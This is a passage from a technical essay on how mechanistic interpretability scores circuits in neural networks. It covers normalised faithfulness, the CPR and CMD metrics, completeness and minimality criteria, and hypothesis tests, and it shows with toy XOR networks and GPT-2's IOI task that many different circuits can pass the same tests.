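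The result has limits. One algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first shape to an intermediate variable, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible networks were too small for it. A map can exist even if training can't find it. In the IOI task, a map learned on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with different names.

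The usual reply is to restrict the map, normally to linear functions. Geiger and colleagues oppose building this restriction into the theory because it could exclude real structure. They cite simple recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, and treat each choice of map as a hypothesis to test. But IIA alone can't test that hypothesis if a complex map scores 100% on an untrained model.

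Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. If there is independent evidence that the model encodes a feature linearly, a linear map is reasonable. Otherwise, researchers have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed rule for doing so. Researchers had the same debate about probes and didn't resolve it. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations, and a powerful probe can learn to compute the property itself.

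Another reason to prefer linear maps for transformers is that attention heads and MLPs can directly use information that is encoded linearly. Apart from a rescaling, they start by applying a linear map to what they read from the residual stream. This supports using linear maps for variables that the next component reads, but doesn't prove that every variable is encoded linearly.

Researchers can check any map in two ways. They can fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model. If it scores equally well there, the original score isn't evidence about what the model learned. They can also test the map on new names or sentence forms, as in the IOI experiment. This second check is only a partial safeguard, because Sutter and colleagues' maps did generalise to new inputs of the same kind.

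Most circuit studies remove or replace whole heads, edges or neurons without training a map, so no map can add computation. This objection therefore applies much more to claims that a network implements a particular algorithm than to the ablation scores of circuits.

### Two tied circuits in a toy network

*Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 series of posts, compares notions of agreement on networks small enough to list every subcircuit. The main example is an MLP with two small hidden layers, trained on XOR. Several subcircuits give the right answer on all four inputs. The series focuses on two of them, numbers 34 and 44, and compares them with the full network.

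The first tests compare only outputs. With random noise added to the inputs, the two circuits still match the network almost equally well. Circuit 34 makes the same decision as the network slightly more often, but its logits follow the network's less closely near the input (0, 0). Much larger inputs, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1), don't clearly separate the circuits either.

The next tests change the values of individual neurons, either within their normal range (an ordinary change) or far outside it (an extreme change). For neurons that the circuit shares with the network, the same change should have the same effect on both. Changing a neuron outside the circuit should have little effect on the network's output.

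The last group of tests treats the whole circuit as one component and combines its activations on one input with the rest of the network's on another. Call the two inputs clean and corrupted. The tests produce four scores:

- Sufficiency: restoring the circuit's clean activations in the corrupted run brings back the clean answer.
- Necessity: putting the circuit's corrupted activations into the clean run removes the clean answer.
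- Completeness: restoring the rest of the network in the corrupted run doesn't bring back the clean answer.
- Independence: corrupting the rest of the network in the clean run doesn't remove the clean answer.

| Test | Circuits 34 and 44 |
|---|---|
| Outputs on the four exact inputs | Both match the network |
| Outputs on noisy or very large inputs | No clear winner |
| Ordinary changes inside the circuit | 34 follows the network slightly better |
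| Extreme changes inside the circuit | Little difference, and most subcircuits pass |
| Ordinary changes outside the circuit | Both pass |
| Extreme changes outside the circuit | Both fail, as do all the other subcircuits |
| Sufficiency and necessity | No decision, since several subcircuits have perfect scores |
| Completeness and independence | 34 has the highest score of all |

Sufficiency and independence both start the circuit with clean information and the rest of the network with corrupted information. But neurons outside a restored circuit can still help produce the answer, which may be why independence distinguished between the circuits while sufficiency didn't.

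Extreme changes inside the circuit probably reveal little, because the neurons' outputs level off at large values and many different circuits react alike. Extreme changes outside the circuit break every candidate, which the series presents as evidence that the boundary between a circuit and the rest of the network isn't clean. This would refute a claim that the outside neurons don't matter at any value, but not a claim limited to normal values, since ordinary changes outside the circuit had little effect. A claim about interventions therefore needs a stated range, just as a claim about outputs needs a domain.

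Even the counterfactual scores didn't fully single out one circuit, because Circuit 34 is a set of neurons, and versions of it with different connections received the same scores. The four scores come from only four inputs to a single network, so they show that these tests can disagree, but not which is best in general.

The results also changed with the network's training. The original network was trained on noisy inputs. In another network trained almost without noise, circuit 44 was more robust to noise than circuit 47, while circuit 47 did better on very large inputs. Some subcircuits also gave better answers than the full network under noise. This is a success if the subcircuits are compared with the correct answers, but a mismatch if they are compared with the network.

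### Whether "the same algorithm" has a precise meaning

The highest of the four steps has no accepted definition. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise equivalence relation between programs can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm".

Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers shows the problem. The modern version repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, passing through 30, 12 and 6. It takes more steps but doesn't require division. Most mathematicians still call both versions Euclid's algorithm.

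Whether people judge two algorithms to be the same also depends on their purpose. Suppose one program produces a long text and a second program processes it. We can store the whole text, or save memory by running the first program again whenever the second needs another character. Blass and colleagues give conditions under which storing the text takes time proportional to the length of the input, while rerunning the program takes time proportional to the square of that length but uses very little memory. Someone with a small device would call these different algorithms, while someone with plenty of time and memory might consider the difference an implementation detail.

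Even for one person with a fixed purpose, small differences between programs can add up. Quicksort can split a list around the median of three of its elements. Using five or seven instead hardly seems to change the algorithm. But if we keep increasing the number until we take the median of the whole list, finding the first splitting element is almost as hard as sorting. An equivalence relation doesn't allow a chain of such small changes to end in a different algorithm, because if each program is equivalent to the next, the first must be equivalent to the last.

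These examples count against a single definition for all purposes, but not against a precise definition for a particular purpose. Blass and colleagues expect different purposes to lead to different notions of sameness. The purpose of a circuit claim might be to predict the model's mistakes or the effect of editing a particular head. Those purposes require the circuit to match the model on different inputs and under different interventions.

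Later proposals define sameness more specifically. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of a program's steps, so two programs can be written differently and still express the same algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its title with the earlier paper, uses a metric, which measures the distance between algorithms. This avoids the problem with chains, because many small distances can add up to a large one.

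Whether two algorithms compute the same thing also depends on the level of detail. Geiger and colleagues show this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbouring elements and swapping those in the wrong order. They start with a causal model that contains every comparison, simplify it to one that keeps only the list after each pass, and finally to one that maps the unsorted list directly to the sorted one. Every correct sorting method fits that last model, so bubble sort and quicksort are the same at that level.

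In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define an interpretation as a high-level causal model with a chosen level of detail. Its implementations are all the circuits that it correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and approximately equivalent if every implementation of one is close to some implementation of the other.

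This definition must also restrict which maps between circuits and interpretations are allowed. If every map is allowed, an interpretation can have so many implementations that equivalence means very little, and Sun and Toneva cite a result by Sutter and colleagues for this. If only one map is allowed and the interpretation is the circuit itself, the circuit is its only implementation, so even a change of weights that preserves the method counts as a difference.

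The practical test compares models without anyone having to describe their interpretations. It makes variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour, then measures how well a linear map can convert one model's activations into another's. If two models share an interpretation, a variant of the first should, on average, be no closer to the first model than to the second. The score is 1 when a variant is closer to its own model half the time, and 0 when it is always closer to its own model.

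The test was calibrated on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Six hand-designed methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, each had 100 variants, and all 600 models were at least 96% accurate. The average score between different sorting methods was 0.43, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. The test can therefore detect a difference in method that barely affects the outputs, and gives a rough measure of how different the methods are.

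On IOI, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the families. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. Sun and Toneva made the variants by changing components that earlier researchers had left out of their IOI circuits. Whether two models count as having the same interpretation therefore depends partly on the prompts, ablations and output measures those researchers used.

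## What published faithfulness scores measure

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score of 87% for IOI depended on a choice in each of the six slots. Every published faithfulness score depends on these choices, so two scores with the same name can measure different things.

### Five scores as specifications

Three later papers strongly influenced how researchers score circuits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, the search method that Rai and colleagues later used, and argued that researchers should judge circuits by faithfulness rather than by overlap with known circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the criteria for a good circuit into statistical tests. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares search methods on the same tasks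 and models.

| Score | Output projection | Domain | Ablation | Reference | Equivalence notion | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 (history) | Logit difference between the two names | IOI sentences from 15 templates | Mean over three-name sentences, for heads | Full model | Gap between the two average logit differences, with no set limit | Average over prompts, then compare |
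| Conmy and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Full next-token distribution | A set of prompts for each task | Activations from a corrupted prompt, for edges | Full model | KL divergence, with a threshold for removing an edge | Average over prompts |
| Hanna and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Logit or probability difference, depending on the task | Six tasks with 190 to 2,000 prompts each | Activations from a paired corrupted prompt, for edges | Full model | Normalised score of at least 85% | Average over prompts, then normalise |
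| Shi and colleagues, 2024 (history) | The task's own score, such as a probability difference | The tasks of six known circuits | Zero, or activations from a paired corrupted prompt, for edges | Full model | Circuit and model outscore each other about equally often | Count over prompts, then test for significance |
| Mueller and colleagues, 2025 (in current use) | Logit difference | Four tasks with fixed pairs of prompts | Activations from the paired prompt | Full model | Normalised score, either as high as possible or as close to 1 as possible | Average over prompts, then over circuit sizes |

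Conmy and colleagues' best-known results use hand-found circuits as the reference, even though the reference column looks uniform. The score against those circuits also depends on the ablation. For IOI, it fell from 0.869 to 0.539 when they ablated with zeros.

Most current work uses a normalised logit difference. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark's scores to compare eight new search methods from three teams. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports one of these scores for Llama 3.1. Nikankin and colleagues accept the smallest circuit with a normalised score above 80%. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead report KL divergence, the circuit's accuracy, the model's accuracy without the circuit, and the proportion of edges in the circuit.

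### Normalised faithfulness

The normalised score places a circuit on a scale between two runs of the same model:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the average of the chosen output measure, M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. With resample ablation, running the empty circuit amounts to running the model on the corrupted prompt. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and a score of 1 means its average equals the full model's.

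The zero point therefore depends on the corrupted prompts. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues replaced the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely, so m(∅) is close to 0. For subject-verb agreement, they changed "keys" to "key", which makes the model prefer the opposite verb. Suppose the model averages 0.6 on the clean prompts and −0.6 on the corrupted ones. A circuit that favors neither verb would score 50%, and a circuit would need an average of only 0.42, or 70% of the model's, to score 85%. In IOI, the same score requires about 85% of the model's logit difference.

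The score f can fall below 0 or above 1. If m(M) is 4 and m(∅) is 0, a circuit that omits the heads that push against the right name might have an m(C) of 5, so f would be 1.25. With the same values, a circuit that keeps those heads but omits the name movers might have an m(C) of −1, so f would be −0.25. If the model and the empty circuit do almost equally well, the denominator is tiny and f can take almost any value.

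Normalised scores outside the range 0 to 1 aren't rare, although Nikankin and colleagues write that scores typically fall within it. In one of Rai and colleagues' comparisons, a GPT-2 circuit found on IOI sentences about three people scored −0.85 on sentences of the same kind. In the shared task, circuits for IOI in Gemma-2 averaged 3.20 across circuit sizes, so their preference for the right name, measured relative to the empty circuit's, was on average more than three times the model's.

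### Rewarding performance or closeness

Whether 3.20 is a triumph or a failure depends on the purpose of the score. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two goals: finding components that help the model do a task, and finding all components that affect the task, including harmful ones. They propose a separate summary for each:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

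C_k is the circuit that a search method returns when it may keep a proportion k of the model's edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average score across circuit sizes, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance of the score from 1, and 0 is best. CPR uses the full model only to set the scale, since a circuit that exceeds the model's performance scores higher than one that matches it.

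CMD and CPR can rank methods differently only when some circuits score above 1, meaning higher than the model itself. Otherwise, CMD = 1 − CPR. The table shows three hypothetical methods.

| Method | f with up to half of the edges | f with more than half | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Method B wins on CPR and method A on CMD. CPR can't distinguish A, which always matches the model, from C, which never does.

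The ranking of real methods can also change with the metric. Arad and colleagues report that, for Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions, a method that discards edges with inconsistent effects had a better CPR than one version of EAP-IG (1.22 compared with 1.05) but a far worse CMD (0.45 compared with 0.14). They conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

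The two numbers in each pair describe different circuits. The average distance from 1 can't be smaller than the distance of the average from 1, so for any one set of circuits, CMD ≥ |1 − CPR|. Yet an ensemble method in the shared task had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 for IOI in GPT-2. If the circuits were the same, its CMD would be at least 1.43. Mueller and colleagues explain in their appendix that they compute CPR by keeping the edges with the highest importance scores, which favours edges that help. For CMD, they keep the edges with the largest scores in absolute value, helpful or harmful. A method that does well on both has therefore produced two sets of circuits, one that performs strongly and another that stays close to the model.

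Large circuits dominate both summaries. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and interpolate between them, so half of the range consists of circuits with more than half of the edges. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.75, the same as if f stayed at 0 up to half of the edges and then rose steadily to 1. If a method's circuits scored 0 with up to 2% of the edges and 1 with 5% or more, its CMD would be about 0.035, close to the 0.03 that several leading methods achieved for IOI in GPT-2. So a CMD that low doesn't guarantee a good circuit with 1% or 2% of the edges, the size Hanna and colleagues were aiming for.

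*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises another objection to CMD. A method that correctly identifies strong harmful components will include them early, which lowers f and makes CMD worse. For this reason, the paper reports CMD only in its appendix. The objection is sound if the aim is to list important components. But a small circuit with many harmful components and few helpful ones behaves differently from the model, and CMD correctly reflects that difference.

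The benchmark also includes a small model trained to implement a known IOI circuit, which allows a check that doesn't rely on behaviour. Mueller and colleagues scored how well each method ranked this model's true edges above the others, with 1 as a perfect score. Patching every edge separately scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of random rankings, although the same method had one of the best CMDs for IOI in GPT-2 (0.02). They suggest that using fewer examples may have lowered its score, and that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

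### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then computed a percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages can give a very different score, even with only two prompts.

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a percentage of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
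| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 1.75 | 175% |

The ratio of the means is 1.75 / 2.25, or 78%, while the mean of the ratios is 175%. With a threshold of 80%, the circuit fails under the first calculation and passes under the second.

The ratio of means is a weighted average of the per-prompt percentages, with each prompt weighted in proportion to the model's logit difference, so prompt 1 counts eight times as much as prompt 2. The mean of ratios weights every prompt equally, so a prompt on which the model has a small positive logit difference can dominate the result. Percentages can also be misleading on prompts that the model gets wrong. If the model's logit difference is −0.5 and the circuit's is 0.5, the circuit produces the right name but scores −100%.

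Miller and colleagues compared both calculations for the IOI circuit and found substantially higher percentages when they averaged the ratios. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. The outliers are weak evidence of failure because they could come from tiny denominators, but the spread of the middle half is stronger evidence.

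Papers calculate faithfulness in different ways. Hanna and colleagues average performance over a task and then normalise it, whereas Nikankin and colleagues normalise the score for each prompt and then average. Their thresholds of 85% and 80% are therefore not comparable.

Both calculations also let errors in opposite directions cancel. In the example, the circuit's logit difference is 2 below the model's on prompt 1 and 1 above it on prompt 2. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as the gap between the averages, which is only 0.5 here. Shi and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between the circuit's score and the model's on each prompt before averaging, which gives 1.5.

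Benchmarks average scores again, over tasks and models. Before averaging, the MIB leaderboard applies a sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1, so that no single column dominates. Raising a column's CPR from 1 to 2 then adds 0.15 to its contribution, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues knew that faithfulness alone wasn't enough. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits that run in parallel, and either one can produce the answer. Each is perfectly faithful alone, but an explanation that mentions only one leaves out half of what the model does. They therefore added two criteria, with F standing for the average logit difference:

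- A circuit C is complete if |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C. The circuit and the model must stay similar when the same nodes are removed from each.
- C is minimal if, for every node v in C, some subset K of the other nodes makes |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| large. Every node must matter in at least one situation.

In the example, K can be the whole circuit that the explanation mentions. Removing K leaves an empty circuit, which can't do the task, but the model still has its second circuit. The difference is large, so the explanation is incomplete.

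A circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built by a greedy search to maximize the difference. The random subsets and classes gave small differences, but the greedy search found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own definition, and they say it fails the most challenging tests. The circuit did better on minimality, since every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value in some situation.

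"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right name. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the main circuit's 0.46, so faithfulness alone would favour the simpler circuit. Tests on random subsets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete, although the greedy search found similarly large differences for both circuits.

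Niels and Iván, in the 2023–24 winter cohort of a research training programme, showed that the formulas can fail to match the ideas behind them. In their toy network, node A does the task perfectly. Nodes +1 and −1 always output 1 and −1, and the network adds all three outputs. The two constants cancel when both are present, but zero-ablating only one of them makes the answer wrong.

| Nodes kept | F |
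|---|---|
| A, +1 and −1 (the full model) | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| Any other set | 0 |

The circuit {A, +1} is incomplete because an empty K gives |0 − 1| = 1. Removing +1 leaves the circuit {A}, for which an empty K gives |1 − 1| = 0 and K = {A} gives |0 − 0| = 0. These are the only subsets, so {A} is complete. Removing a node has therefore made an incomplete circuit complete, although "incomplete" ought to mean that something is missing.

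Minimality has a similar problem. Removing any one node from the full set {A, +1, −1} lowers F from 1 to 0, so the full set is minimal. But {A} is also minimal, and it is equally faithful and complete with a third of the nodes. The definition only covers removing one more node at a time, whereas +1 and −1 must be removed together to leave F unchanged. Even {A, −1} counts as minimal, because removing −1 changes F substantially, although the change is an improvement.

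The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. If +1 and −1 form a single node, removing that node never changes F, so the full set is no longer minimal. Splitting a node can therefore make a circuit with superfluous parts count as minimal. For this reason, Niels and Iván recommend testing the removal of every subset of nodes. This would solve the problem in the toy network but is impractical for large circuits.

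The example relies on zero ablation. Mean and resample ablation would replace each constant with itself, so every set containing A would work. Two nodes that vary between prompts but always cancel could still cause the same problem under those ablations if F measured accuracy. The toy network shows that passing the two criteria can't rule out such a pair in the IOI circuit, not that the circuit contains one.

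A second toy network has a backup node that becomes active only when the main node fails, as some heads in GPT-2 do. A circuit without the backup node reproduces the model's normal behaviour exactly but is incomplete, because removing the main node disables the circuit but not the model. Niels and Iván regard including backups as a design decision with arguments on both sides. Including them makes the circuit more useful for predicting the effects of editing the model, while omitting them gives a simpler account of what the model normally does.

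### Hypothesis tests

A faithfulness score of 87% comes with no rule for deciding whether it is good enough. Shi and colleagues therefore listed what would be true of an ideal circuit and tested each item against chance. In the table, q is a proportion the researcher sets in advance.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Conclusion if the test rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit outscores the model with a probability close to one half | The circuit and the model aren't equivalent |
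| Independence | The score of the model without the circuit is statistically independent of the full model's score | The rest of the model still carries information about the task |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge has a larger effect than removing an irrelevant edge in more than a proportion q of comparisons | That edge is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most a proportion q of random circuits | The circuit beats more random circuits than that |
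| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit in at most a proportion q of cases | The circuit matters more than that |

To test minimality, a researcher needs edges that are known to be irrelevant. Shi and colleagues get them by adding a random path to the circuit, which they assume contributes nothing, and then removing one of the edges the path added.

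A circuit passes the strict tests (equivalence, independence and minimality) if the evidence is too weak to reject the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier. It passes the sufficiency and partial necessity tests only if the test rejects the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing harder. Researchers can also adjust the difficulty of these last two tests by changing the size of the random circuits.

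Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from compiled Tracr models, whose wiring is known, and behaved as ideal circuits should. The other four came from trained transformers and met the criteria to varying degrees. The induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns, passed two of the three strict tests, and the circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test. For two of the four, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. All four were still far from random subnetworks.

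A circuit can fail the equivalence test while differing very little from the model, because the test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores by how much. Shi and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 0.1, so the circuit may score higher on 40% to 60% of prompts. A circuit whose logit difference is always 0.001 below the model's would fail on a reasonably large sample, while one that is 5 too high on half of the prompts and 5 too low on the rest would pass. The IOI circuit's average logit difference is lower than the model's, so it could well fail this test even if its 87% score is accurate.

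The independence test has a similar limitation. If certain sentences raise the scores of both the full model and the model without the circuit, the two sets of scores are dependent, even if the model without the circuit always chooses the wrong name. The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it would miss a pair of edges that cancel, as Wang and colleagues' criterion does.

### Whole nodes or selected edges

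Many search methods return a list of edges, but researchers often run the circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of every node on the list. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation. In edge-level evaluation, the selected edges carry clean activations and all others carry activations from the corrupted prompt.

Source-level evaluation can restore many more edges than the search selected. Pythia-1.4B, the largest model studied, has 24 layers with 16 heads and one MLP each, and its graph has 80,581 edges. A head in the first layer connects to the output and to all 17 components in each of the 23 later layers, so it has 392 outgoing edges. If a search selects one of them, source-level evaluation restores the other 391 as well.

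Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to find circuits for a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated words, then A B C, and must continue with D. They extracted circuits separately for rare and common words in five Pythia models and collected the edges that appeared under every condition. Depending on the model, these shared edges alone gave an accuracy of 12% to 62% at the edge level and 51% to 99% at the source level. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher at the source level in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%.

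The 85 points apply only to this shared core. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B already averaged 88% accuracy at the edge level, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 12 points. The inflation is therefore worst where the selected edges are least sufficient, which is also where researchers most need the test to reveal a problem.

Keeping extra edges doesn't always improve a score. For the IOI circuit, it lowered the percentages that Miller and colleagues measured, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

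Mueller and colleagues address the problem in how they measure circuit size. Their benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing edges when a circuit includes that node, so methods that select nodes do much worse than methods that select edges. For IOI in GPT-2, a fast approximation to activation patching had a CMD of 0.38 when it scored nodes and 0.03 when it scored edges.

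## Whether a passing circuit is the only one

A high faithfulness score shows that one circuit passes a test, but not how many others would pass. Finding one circuit that meets a specification establishes that such a circuit exists, but saying "this is the mechanism the model uses" is a claim of identification, in the statistical sense, and requires evidence that rules out rival explanations.

Identifying a circuit, unlike showing that one exists, requires any other circuits in P(S) to lead to the same answer to the researcher's question. It also requires the circuit's parts to do in the intact model what they do in the test, where everything else is ablated. Some non-uniqueness is trivial, because adding an idle edge to a passing circuit gives another passing circuit. It is a serious problem when very different circuits pass, as two did in the toy XOR network from *Which Circuit is it?*.

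### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on XOR. They ran each subgraph as its own network, which amounts to zero ablation, and found 85 "perfect" circuits, meaning circuits that got every validation input right.

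They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. For example, suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so it gives 0 for 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and 2 for 11. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any value above 0.5 as "true", but an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5. Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from reducing continuous activations to two labels.

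Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and used interchange interventions to look for it in the network. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to map them onto neurons with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so a perfect score didn't show which algorithm the network used or where in the network it ran.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

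These totals overstate the number of substantially different explanations, since two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one unnecessary edge. But choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. XOR is also a simple test, with only four input combinations apart from noise, so Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They enumerated circuits in its last few layers and found 3,209. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

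### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

GPT-2 small has too many subgraphs to enumerate, so *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched for alternative circuits. Its search learns which edges to keep by minimising a loss that is lower when the circuit gives right answers, has few edges, and leaves out edges that perform poorly without it. After finding one circuit, it adds a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges and searches again. On IOI, this produced two circuits, A and B.

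| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

A and B share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46. A and B also share 64.2% of their nodes, but each uses around 70% of all the nodes, so random sets of nodes would overlap almost as much. Even without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points gave circuits that shared only 18.5% of their edges.

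The last row of the table gives a reason to doubt the paper's conclusion that both circuits are active when the model runs normally. When A is removed and the rest of the model is left running, accuracy falls to about chance, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remain. B does the task when everything else is set to zero, and if it were an independent route to the answer, it should also work here, unless it depends on the 96 edges it shares with A. The experiment therefore shows that two very different sets of GPT-2's connections can each do the task alone, but not that GPT-2 uses two mechanisms side by side.

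The same paper found a circuit with just three edges, running from the token embeddings through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output. It chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. This may be because the head receives no information about where to attend, so it should attend equally to every token, including "John" twice and "Mary" once. Wang and colleagues had classed this head among those that lower the logit of the name they attend to. If it does the same here, it lowers the logit of "John" about twice as much as that of "Mary", and the circuit chooses "Mary". In the intact model, this head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, so the three-edge circuit may get the right answer using a head that normally makes that answer less likely.

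Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%. When the search had to avoid all three, it found no good circuit for a mixture of the two name orders, though it did find sparse, accurate circuits for each order separately.

### How much the specification contributes

All these IOI circuits come from tests that use zero ablation and count an answer as right if the correct name has a higher probability than the other name. The tests include only prompts that GPT-2 gets right, so a circuit with a perfect score picks the same name as GPT-2 on every prompt, though the rest of its output may differ.

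A more demanding specification should admit fewer circuits. Other experiments in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* support this. One varied the objective using Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. A second varied the ablation using ACDC.

| Search | Setting | Measure of overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | Loss based on the task's answer | Lowest overlap between two circuits | 6.4% |
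| Edge Pruning | KL divergence over the vocabulary | Lowest overlap between two circuits | 34.0% |
| ACDC | Zero ablation | Edges in every circuit, as a share of edges in any | 4.3% |
| ACDC | Resample ablation | Edges in every circuit, as a share of edges in any | 28.6% |

The ACDC runs differed only in the order in which the algorithm visited the heads within each layer, which is irrelevant to the task. The results for the different ablations aren't fully comparable, because the same threshold gave an average of 2,195 edges with zero ablation and 353 with resample ablation.

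The paper suggests that KL divergence makes the search look more stable than it is by keeping edges unrelated to the task. Whether those edges belong in the circuit depends on which outputs the claim covers. Much of the non-uniqueness seems to come from the specification, but not all of it, since even under the stricter settings the circuits shared only about a third of their edges.

The paper's theoretical argument also depends on the specification. The paper treats the effects of individual edges on the output as additive. If there are more possible sets of edges than distinguishable outputs, two sets must give nearly the same output.

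A graph with 32,500 edges has about 10^2,200 subsets of 1,200 edges. If we record one logit difference per prompt and can tell 100 values apart, a thousand prompts allow 100^1,000, or 10^2,000, different results. There are more subsets than results, so at least two subsets must give the same result on all thousand prompts. But if we record the logits of all 50,257 tokens, even one prompt allows about 10^100,500 results, and the argument no longer guarantees a match. The counting also shows only that two circuits agree with each other. The proof separately assumes that they agree with the model.

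### Different edges, much the same function

Two circuits can have different edges and still perform the same computation. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the circuits for rare and common words in their copying task. They divided the words into four bands by frequency in the training text, added a mixed control, and took three samples of each, which gave 75 circuits across the five Pythia models.

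Frequency had a real but small effect on which edges ACDC selected. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their edges on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from variation between samples.

They then started from the edges selected in all five conditions and added those selected in only one. Edges that did something specific to rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, however, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

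A core of edges selected in at least three of the five conditions was enough for nearly all of the performance. In the models above 70 million parameters, it closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five conditions and the full circuits. (The smallest model often fails at the task itself, so its results are less informative.)

Complete circuits did not always transfer equally well in both directions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. When they repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, added edges again transferred broadly, but rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

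### Whether the test could have found a difference

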